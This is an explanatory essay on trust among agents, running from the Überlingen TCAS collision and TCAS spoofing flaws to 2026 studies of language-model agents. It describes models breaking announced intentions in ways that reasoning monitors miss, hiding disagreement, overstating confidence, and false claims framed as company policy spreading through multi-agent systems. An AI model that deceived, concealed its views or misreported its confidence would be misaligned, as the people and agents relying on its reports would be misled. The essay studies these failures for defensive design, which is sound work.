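Aviation has used these methods for decades in TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It is mandatory on all commercial aircraft, according to the University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners*. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and relies on the altitude each one reports. It works independently of air traffic controllers and is a last resort if they fail to keep aircraft apart.

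EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) describes two kinds of TCAS alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. The ACAS II Bulletin, a safety newsletter, reminds pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone. A resolution advisory tells the crew how to change their climb or descent. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate these resolution advisories, so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

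On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence of events:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
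| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the crew continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

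Nobody had lied. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. TCAS would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. But the controller's plan depended on the Boeing staying level, and the Boeing's crew was following TCAS. The Tupolev's crew didn't take into account that TCAS had very probably told the Boeing to descend.

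The controller couldn't correct the mistake because his information was too old. He was working alone at two workstations while technicians serviced the equipment, and his radar picture didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the resolution advisory, once the radio channel was free, but another aircraft was calling the controller on a different frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe had noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by telephone.

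The Tupolev crew had no clear rule for whether to follow the controller or TCAS. Their manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, but it prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The BFU found that international rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, so they had to choose between the conflicting instructions for the first time with about half a minute left.

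Aviation rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller contradicts it. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, asked countries to stress this in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, which it circulated in August 2002. The UK CAA's current rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires the same and forbids manoeuvres in the direction opposite to the advisory. Under that rule, pilots must also change their path as little as the advisory allows and return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over. The controller must not try to redirect them until then.

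A TCAS advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction because it is coordinated with the other aircraft and uses newer data than the controller's radar. A controller may know much more about the surrounding traffic, but in the last half-minute the crew mainly needs to know which way the other aircraft will go.

A fixed order still needs a way to cope with an agent that disobeys it. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its advisories only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending almost together, so they never met this condition. AeroSafety World (2009) describes a later version, 7.1, that immediately reverses both advisories if one aircraft descends when it should climb.

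### When an attacker triggers the advisory

Giving TCAS the highest authority also makes it a more valuable target. On 21 January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) announced an advisory on two weaknesses in the system. According to CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an attacker with suitable radio equipment can transmit false positions that make nonexistent aircraft appear on the cockpit display and may trigger resolution advisories, and no fix is available.

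The other weakness lets an attacker impersonate a ground station and switch off resolution advisories by setting the system's sensitivity to its lowest level. Airlines can fix this by installing a newer transponder or the successor system, ACAS X. The University of Genoa reports that its researchers triggered false alerts and disabled a critical function on certified equipment of the kind airliners carry. CISA considers attacks outside a laboratory unlikely and knows of none.

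A crew that receives a false resolution advisory faces the opposite problem from the Tupolev's crew. The controller may correctly tell them that no other aircraft is there, but the rule requires them to follow TCAS. Ranking the controller first would solve this problem but bring back the one at Überlingen. The current rule is probably safer as long as genuine conflicts are much more common than attacks.

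The limits on each manoeuvre also reduce what an attacker can achieve. A standard advisory calls for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. If a crew followed a false one for 20 seconds, the aircraft would climb or descend about 500 feet, half the usual vertical distance between aircraft at cruising height. This could disrupt traffic and startle passengers, but would not normally cause a collision by itself.

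### Falling back too often

A fallback action that the agent always takes is safe only in a narrow sense. The table compares the expected loss over 1,000 approaches for four ways the car at the lorry could respond to a report of "vehicle". It uses the earlier figures for slowing down and assumes a perfect check whose delay causes a loss of 0.1.

| Response to "vehicle" | 10% of senders always report "vehicle" | 50% of senders always report "vehicle" |
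|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 50 | 50 |
| Stop | 112 | 507 |
| Slow down | 23 | 62 |
| Check first | 14 | 53 |

If 10% of agents are liars, checking is best and slowing down is a good substitute, while stopping every time is worse than having no reports at all. If 50% are liars, the car does best to ignore the reports. Even a precaution that causes little delay would then lose too much time, because the car would take it in about half of all approaches. A saboteur could exploit cars that never adjust their response by sending many false reports until traffic barely moved.

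The designer therefore shouldn't make the fallback rule permanent. The car can record how often its precautions were needless and raise its threshold for taking them when that share grows. But an attacker could exploit this by sending false alarms until cars stopped reacting, then hiding a real obstacle. A safer design would raise the threshold only for reports from other agents and leave the car's response to its own sensors unchanged.

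Frequent false alarms also make people less willing to comply. If two crews each follow 90% of their resolution advisories, and decide independently, both will comply in only 81% of encounters. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that TCAS sometimes gives unnecessary alerts. The BFU explains that the designers restricted reversals partly to preserve pilots' trust in the system. That restriction was one reason TCAS didn't reverse its advisories at Überlingen.

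Attempts to reduce false alarms can also create new weaknesses. According to OPSGROUP's *DC False Alerts*, the command that lets an attacker turn down TCAS's sensitivity was meant to reduce nuisance alerts at some airports.

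## Do language-model agents trust the right reports?

TCAS and the proposed defences for cars follow rules that their designers wrote in advance. An agent built on a language model usually has no such rules and decides each time how far to rely on other agents' reports, which it receives as text. Its designer therefore has to test whether it trusts the right ones.

### One liar among four scouts

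In Anthropic's scout experiment of August 2026, a listener relied on the reports of four scouts without knowing that one of them was a liar. Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies, one that trusts everyone and averages the reports, and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it.

Suppose two honest scouts report that traffic on a route is moving at 60 kilometres an hour, and the liar reports 15. The average is 45, so a listener that trusts everyone would wrongly choose another route where traffic is moving at 50. A listener that had identified the liar would choose correctly and would also stop believing the liar about routes that no other scout has seen. But if only one honest scout had contradicted the liar, the listener couldn't tell which of the two was lying.

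Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time, even when the liar lied more often. The accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the policy of ignoring the liar, and the models ranked in the same order in four different scenarios. The better models therefore used the contradictions to some extent without a prompt to look for them.

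### One informed member among four

Anthropic's experiment tested whether agents in groups of four would believe a lone source that was right. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and only one member knew each decisive fact. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The members discussed scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. The majority in Mythos 5 groups voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost 100% of the time.

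### Why more suspicion is not a general remedy

Making agents more suspicious of every report would help against the liar in the scout experiment, but it would make the hidden-profile groups perform even worse.

Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses, and the facts they share favour house A by odds of 4 to 1. One agent then reports that A has cracked foundations. An honest agent would report this in 60% of cases where B is the better choice and in 3% of cases where A is, a likelihood ratio of 20. If the listener thinks that 5% of agents would send such a report regardless of the facts, the ratio falls to 7.9, which still shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 for B. If the listener thinks that 20% would, the ratio falls to 3.0, which is too low to overturn the original odds, and the group buys A despite its cracked foundations.

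In the scout experiment one source in four was a liar, so an initial suspicion of 25% would have been right. In the hidden-profile groups the best initial suspicion was close to zero. Anthropic concludes that adjusting agents' overall level of trust to fix either problem makes the other worse, and notes that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

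An agent could do well in both experiments by distrusting reports that contradict other reports, but not those that contradict only the group's conclusion. The lying scout contradicted other reports about the same route, whereas the informed member contradicted only the group's conclusion, because nobody else had reported anything about the foundations. Mythos 5 had the best results in both experiments, which suggests that a model can be wary of liars and still open to a lone source.

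### Why the informed member loses

The hidden-profile groups could have scored low because the informed members kept quiet or because the others ignored them. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* by privately asking each agent for its answer in every round and comparing it with the agent's public answer.

In their model of discussion, an agent that disagrees with the majority conceals this with probability c. If it does, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, the open disagreement prompts agents to reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than away from it. A small minority that is right can grow only if:

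c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the minority can win as long as agents conceal their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models in August and September 2026. Telling agents to answer honestly made them conceal less, and telling them to value cohesion made them conceal more. As the theoretical model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further their concealment rate rose above the limit. The same pattern appeared on a set of medical cases and on HiddenBench, 65 hidden-profile tasks from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). The pattern was unclear on a fourth set of questions.

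Models that reason at length before answering hid their disagreement less often but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well as in public. When the researchers switched reasoning off in the same models, groups gained more from discussion. Reasoning models also tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often and gained more from discussion.

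These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that more capable models do better on hidden profiles, but one difference between the experiments may matter. In the hidden-profile task that Mansuri and colleagues designed, an agent could send only a recommendation and at most one private fact per round, so a capable model could not use arguments to persuade the others.

Telling agents to share their private answers may not be enough to improve group discussion. When every agent had to state its private answer, only GPT-4o-mini groups gained noticeably more from discussion. The other three models in that test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private.

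### Agreement that carries little evidence

A receiver should also be careful about relying on how many agents agree, because some may be hiding their disagreement. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents a private view that opposed their group's norm and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. All eight models usually conformed in public, from 64% of the time for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7.

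An agent that privately agrees would presumably say so nearly every time, but GPT-4o-mini also says "I agree" in 64% of the cases where it privately disagrees. Its public agreement is therefore at most about 1.6 times (1/0.64) as probable when it really agrees as when it doesn't. For Kimi-K2.7 the ratio is 1.06, so its agreement is almost no evidence of what it believes. The scenarios put agents under social pressure, and the ratio should be higher where there is less pressure. A designer can avoid the problem by collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

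An agent that resists a majority may not have better judgement than one that conforms. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed less when the majority belonged to a different group. They hadn't checked the facts, so they would presumably resist a correct majority from another group just as readily as a wrong one.

### Senders that report the truth plus their bias

Language models also send reports, and a receiver needs to know how they behave when their aims differ from its own. In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, a sender with a known bias can credibly report only which of several ranges contains the truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as senders: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi-K3 and Llama 3.3 70B. In each of 39,569 calls, a model saw a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff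 rule, and wrote one message.

The models typically reported the true number plus their bias, rather than a vague range. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the motorway example, a van that needs a 30-metre gap and has a bias towards 4 metres more would report needing 34 metres.

The researchers measured how much a receiver could learn on a scale from 0, where messages reveal nothing, to 1, where they reveal which of 20 equal intervals contains the number. The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages:

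| Bias | Same bias for the van | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 metre | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 4 metres | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 8 metres | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 12 metres | 0.82 | 0.18 |

At the largest bias, the messages contained about 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

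A receiver can use this information only if it knows the bias. A car that knows the van wants 4 extra metres can subtract them, but one that takes the report literally opens too long a gap. If half of all vans want 1 extra metre and half want 12, a car that can't tell them apart does best on average by subtracting 6.5, but is still wrong by 5.5 metres every time. A receiver could learn a particular sender's bias from a record of its past requests and true needs, as long as the bias stayed the same.

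The models also had no reason to be vague in this experiment. The researchers worked out the receiver's interpretation afterwards from the messages, so it corrected for any constant exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender who adds the bias to every report reveals everything, yet has a smaller average loss than one who plays the equilibrium by reporting ranges. With a bias of 0.12, the losses are 0.014 and 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models are honest, and they note that the test doesn't show what models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

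### What changed when models learned the structure

In another test, the researchers told each model that the equilibrium consists of ranges and how many there are, but not where the boundaries are. The four models that reason before answering often stated a correct range. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. The other four models almost never did.

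At a bias of 0.01, the hint reduced the information in the reasoning models' messages to between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the theoretical 0.53. The hint also increased the senders' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A sentence or two in a sender's instructions, which the receiver may never see, can therefore remove nearly half of what the receiver could learn.

It is less clear that the models worked out the ranges themselves. When the researchers gave them a count of ranges that no equilibrium can have, Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated the true ranges in 9 to 35% of its messages. The other models almost never did, so they may have been applying a familiar formula to whatever count they were given.

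The messages in the experiment also varied in format. Some gave a number, some gave a range, and others gave only a range's label, such as "Interval 7". The researchers' original program read "Interval 7" as the number 7, so its results wrongly showed GPT-5.5 revealing very little. A receiving agent could make the same mistake, which is another reason to set the message format in advance.

### Announced intentions

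The same models may be much less reliable about what they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, 2026) gave each of nine models the rules of a game, the action it had supposedly announced and the other players' announcements. Each model then chose its action privately. On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of cases.

| Model | Share of announcements broken |
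|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% |

Many of these departures harmed nobody. In one game, one volunteer's sacrifice is enough to save the whole group, so a model that had announced it would volunteer could back out without hurting the others if another player had announced the same. When a profitable departure was available, the models took it 73% of the time if it was harmless and 38% of the time if it hurt the group. But even a departure that is harmless on its own can cause trouble in joint action, because two volunteers who each rely on the other's announcement may both back out.

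The rates probably overstate how often models break promises of their own, because the researchers assigned the announcements and instructed each model to maximise its outcome. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, so a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for signs of deceit would miss these cases.

Both this study and the one on biased senders tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's factual reports were very informative, but it broke more than half of its assigned announcements. A receiver should therefore keep separate records of an agent's factual reports and its stated intentions.

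### Does talk make play steadier?

Even an unreliable announcement might help if it made the agent's behaviour less erratic. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds each. The players' interests ranged from conflicting to shared across the games. The agents used four small models: Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B. In half of the 19,200 pairings, the agents exchanged one non-binding sentence before each move.

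Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the same four models, found a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate.

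Qwen and Granite accounted for most of the average improvement. Qwen's switching rate fell by 83 percentage points and Granite's by 74, compared with 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Without messages, Qwen and Granite usually switched on every move. This is unsteady by the researchers' measure, but a partner that noticed the pattern could predict the next move.

Steadier play also doesn't show that the agents believed each other. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with different messages, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. When they presented the unrelated text as the partner's message, switching rose by 8.2 points. Qwen therefore responded to what its partner wrote, but some of the reduction came from having any text at all. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching as much as the real message did.

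Talk did raise the average payoff, by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round in games with payoffs from 0 to 5. But the models were small and the partners weren't trying to deceive each other. A steadying message could do harm if its sender meant to exploit it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) examines this with a player that signals cooperation and then doesn't cooperate.

### How far to rely on stated confidence

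An agent that passes on a result can also state how likely the result is to be right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of success on open problems in mathematics, and other models overestimate theirs on ordinary tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time.

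Such a gap can easily lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a review takes an hour, and a fault takes 20 minutes to fix if the review catches it but three hours if it is fixed later. If the chance of a fault is 23%, as the agent's confidence implies, the expected time spent is 41 minutes without the review and 65 with it. If the true chance is 78%, the expected time is 140 minutes without the review and 76 with it. A receiver that trusted the agent's confidence would therefore skip a review that was worth doing.

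Newer models are overconfident to very different degrees. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the average prediction exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, each gap was two or three points wider because predictions fell by less than success rates did.

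Asking the agent to review its finished work doesn't necessarily help. Kaddour and colleagues found that predictions made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. One reason may be that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition* also concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking answers but that a receiver has to recalibrate it before treating it as a probability.

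### Training agents to state and use confidence

Training with proper scoring rules can help. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents based on Qwen3-8B. One agent answered a question and passed its answer and a probability to the other, which could search further or revise the answer. The training rewarded correct answers and scored the stated probability with both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule.

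Before training, the sender's average squared error was 0.35 on logic problems and 0.37 on mathematics. Always reporting 50% would have given an error of 0.25. After training, the errors fell to 0.15 and 0.08. The method reads the probability from the model's internal scores for two words instead of having the model write a number. Models trained to write the number reported confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on logic problems.

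Fan and colleagues then changed the probabilities that the trained receiver saw, while leaving the answers and evidence alone. The table shows how often the final answer was right:

| Probability shown to the receiver | Search, one sender | Search, two senders | Logic, reviewing an answer | Mathematics, reviewing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's own | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
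| None | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| A random number | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

For the search questions, the receiver needed the probability to decide when to look further. When it reviewed an answer in logic or mathematics, it could judge the reasoning itself and had little need for the probability. A random number still misled it there, because it had learned to rely on honest confidence reports.

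A lying agent could probably do more damage than random numbers by attaching 99% to the answers it wanted the receiver to accept. Fan and colleagues didn't test this. Their agents all came from the same model and had no reason to mislead each other. A company could train its own agents this way, but an agent from another company could send any probability.

### What happens when the clock keeps running

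Most of these experiments let each agent take as long as it needed while nothing else changed. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) instead used a game in which a timer runs while the agents compose their messages. One agent sees a bomb, the other has the manual for defusing it, and they can communicate only by text.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 27B and InternVL 3.5 38B each attempted ten bombs with three or four puzzles apiece, and none defused any. Ten pairs of people defused an average of 2.8 of the ten, though they could speak instead of typing. Nine of the 20 people were new to the game. The models date from before mid-2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

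Time pressure was only part of the problem. On bombs with one puzzle, the models succeeded 9.5% of the time with the timer running and 24.4% when it stopped while they were composing. On the larger bombs, stopping the timer let Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defuse one each, but it also raised the share of failures caused by three wrong moves rather than by running out of time, from 34% to half. The agents often used the extra time to act on more wrong beliefs. Parekh and colleagues also found that models failed to notice when information from their partner was implausible, even though neither partner was trying to deceive the other.

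Longer reasoning might catch more of these errors, but in early trials models often used more than 4,000 tokens (fragments of text) to reason about each turn, which took about a minute. The researchers therefore switched extended reasoning off. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 800 metres in a minute, so a model that needs that long can't judge a report about the next junction in time.

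*ROAR* (October 2026), a test based on multiplayer shooting games, found that cooperative tasks were especially sensitive to delay. A target might have moved by the time an agent fired. Two small models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, kept or slightly improved their scores in competitive and mixed games when play became real-time, though they were weaker in turn-based play. A model that judges reports well in a turn-based test may therefore lose its advantage to a faster model in real time.

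None of these experiments combines real-time action with a sender that chooses its lies. Anthropic's lying scout followed a script, so it couldn't build trust before telling one valuable lie or restrict its lies to routes that no other scout could see. The listener also had time to compare all the reports before each decision. A liar that knew the deadline could wait to send its report until the listener had no time left to compare it with the others.

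## How does one false report spread through a joint plan?

A false report can harm agents that never received it. If a car wrongly reports that the left lane is closed ahead, and the cars behind it believe this and pass it on, a line of traffic may change lanes unnecessarily. A false promise can do as much damage without being repeated. If a car announces that it will open a gap and then doesn't, the merge that needed the gap fails, even though every other car did its part. Checking facts helps against the false lane closure but not the broken promise, so a designer has to guard against each separately.

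### Following the agents in front

A false belief can spread among agents that are all honest and reason correctly. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992 and called it an informational cascade. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that language-model agents face the same risk, because repeated claims can start a cascade even when no agent has learned anything new.

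Suppose software agents choose one after another between two code libraries, A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each agent runs its own test, which is right two times out of three. It can see which library the earlier agents chose, but not their test results. The first agent follows its test. If the second agent's test contradicts the first agent's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume the second agent follows its own test too.

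If the first two agents both choose B, the third can infer that two tests favoured B, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds are then 4 to 1 for B. Even if the third agent's own test favours A, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so it still chooses B. Later agents can't infer its test result from its choice, so each of them is in the same position as the third, and a hundred agents can all choose B on the evidence of only two tests.

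In this example, the group settles on the worse library 20% of the time. If 101 agents instead took a majority vote based on their private tests, they would choose the worse library less than 0.1% of the time. If the first agent deliberately chooses the worse library and nobody suspects it, the group's chance of settling on that library rises from 20% to 47%.

Agents can prevent the cascade by sharing their test results as well as their choices. A later agent can also break it with a single test whose likelihood ratio is above 4, but only if it realises how little evidence the agreement contains. An agent that treats a hundred choices as a hundred independent tests is double-counting on a large scale.

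### A threshold for spreading errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model an error among language-model agents as an infection. They follow one false claim through a network whose links show which agents read which others' messages. An agent has adopted the claim once its output states the claim or depends on it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it along each link with probability β, and drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, then:

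next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − the product of (1 − βsⱼ) over every agent j that i reads]

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of those agents passes the claim on. Suppose five agents all read one another, β is 0.37 and nobody recovers. If one agent starts with the claim, the formula gives an average of 50% of the group affected after one round, 80% after two and 95% after three.

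While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if β times the network's spectral radius is greater than δ. The spectral radius is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. It is roughly the factor by which exposure to the claim multiplies with each round of messages.

Suppose five agents all read one another and each starts with the number 1. If each agent replaces its number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, every 1 becomes a 4, so the spectral radius is 4. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with four others that don't read each other. If the centre starts with 2 and the others with 1, the same step gives the centre 4 and the others 2. Every number doubles, so the spectral radius is 2.

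With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, a claim would die out in the star, since 0.1 × 2 is less than 0.3, but it would spread in the fully connected group. To estimate β and δ for real agents, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in groups of five and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the codeword:

| Network | Spectral radius | β | δ | Agents affected after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
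| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | Depends on the links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |

The recovery rates are close to zero, but a meaningless codeword gives agents nothing to correct. β also changes with the network, perhaps because an agent that reads one message relies on it more than an agent that reads four. A designer therefore can't use the radius alone to predict the effect of adding links.

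### The threshold fails on a one-way chain

In the paper's chain, each agent sends messages only to the next one. Repeated replacement therefore turns all the agents' numbers into zeros, whatever they start as, so the spectral radius is 0. Since β × 0 is less than 0.005, the criterion predicts that the codeword will die out, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

The spectral radius measures whether an error can persist by circulating among agents, which requires a loop. In a chain, an error reaches each agent from one direction and never comes back, but it can still spread down the chain if agents don't drop it. With a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent would need about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the codeword, and the experiment lasted five rounds. Agents with a deadline will usually act long before the long-run behaviour matters.

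The criterion also fails for the fourth network, where a single return link creates a loop and raises the radius to at least 1. It predicts more spreading than in the plain chain, but fewer agents were affected. The fitted curves don't show this mismatch because Xie and colleagues started every simulated agent at the same level, the average after the first real round, instead of starting with one affected agent at the head of the chain.

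For a chain that runs once, multiplying each link's probability of passing on an error is more useful. If each of the four links passes on an error 92% of the time, the error reaches the fifth agent 72% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require each link to pass on fewer than 47% of errors.

How far a false claim spreads can depend as much on where it enters and how it is worded as on the network. In a star network built with the LangGraph software, a false notice planted in the central agent affected every agent, while one planted in an outer agent affected 9.7% of them. When Xie and colleagues inserted bare false claims into messages, the claims usually reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy, it reached the final result in 85 to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks they tested.

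### One agent that never changes its mind

An infection model treats adopting a claim as all or nothing. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, instead use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in discussion. In each round, an agent's belief becomes:

γ × its original belief + (1 − γ) × [α × its current belief + (1 − α) × the weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs]

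γ is an agent's attachment to its original belief, and α is its resistance to changing its current one. If γ is zero for every agent and one agent never changes its belief, all the agents connected to it eventually adopt that belief, however little weight they give it.

Suppose four agreeable agents are sure that a claim is false and a fifth always insists that it is true. If α is 0.5 and each agent weights its four neighbours equally, the agreeable agents' belief in the claim rises to 12.5% after one round and 74% after ten. If they instead gave the stubborn agent 5% of the weight they give to neighbours, their belief would reach 22% after ten rounds. A low weight therefore protects a group that has to decide soon, but the agents' belief would still approach 100% if they kept talking indefinitely.

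Agents that keep some attachment to their original beliefs don't give in completely to a stubborn agent, and how far they do depends on its position in the network. Suppose the honest agents in a group of six end up giving equal weight to their neighbours and their own original beliefs. The formulas give the stubborn agent a 58% share of the group's final average opinion if it is at the centre of a star, 31% if all the agents are connected to each other, and 23% if it is at the edge of a star.

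Experiments with six language models produced the same order. In each group of six agents, one had instructions to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. That agent overturned 65% of the honest agents' correct answers when it was at the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. These percentages resemble the calculated shares partly by chance, because they measure something different and the example's even split is an assumption. But when Abedini and colleagues fitted their mathematical model to the agents' stated beliefs in the first seven rounds, it explained 77 to 97% of the variation in the last three.

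Adding honest agents generally reduced the attacker's success, but it helped least when the attacker was at the centre. In the example with the even split, the attacker's share would stay above half however large the group became. Making the honest agents more stubborn also helps against a liar, but, like general suspicion, it makes them more likely to ignore a lone informed agent.

### When a chain of agents weakens an error

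Passing work through several agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three language models took turns answering questions on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Of the changes to individual claims from one answer to the next, 54.6% corrected the claim or made it less wrong, and 7.3% made it worse.

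Factual accuracy fell slightly over the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Later models deleted or wrongly "corrected" some claims, so part of the apparent improvement came from making fewer claims.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the chain from differences between the models. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for the first position to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's matches the average for the third. So GPT-5.3 almost certainly always went first and LLaMA always went last, and LLaMA might have scored lower in any position.

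Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, tested newer models on hidden-profile tasks from HiddenBench in groups of four agents. Each agent did part of the work and passed the rest on. When a malicious agent passed on a corrupted intermediate result, groups using GPT-6.1 Sol failed 46% of the tasks they had otherwise solved, and groups using the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B failed 86%. These figures count only tasks that reached the malicious agent.

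The results are probably mixed because later agents remove the errors they can recognise by themselves and pass on the rest. A model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training. It can't do that for a fact that only one other agent has, or for a notice that the project has moved to a new database. No experiment here directly varied whether agents could recognise the errors by themselves. If this explanation is right, adding a reviewer will do little unless the reviewer has its own evidence. In Xie and colleagues' tests, errors spread to every agent even in some groups that included a reviewer.

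### When the plan needs every part

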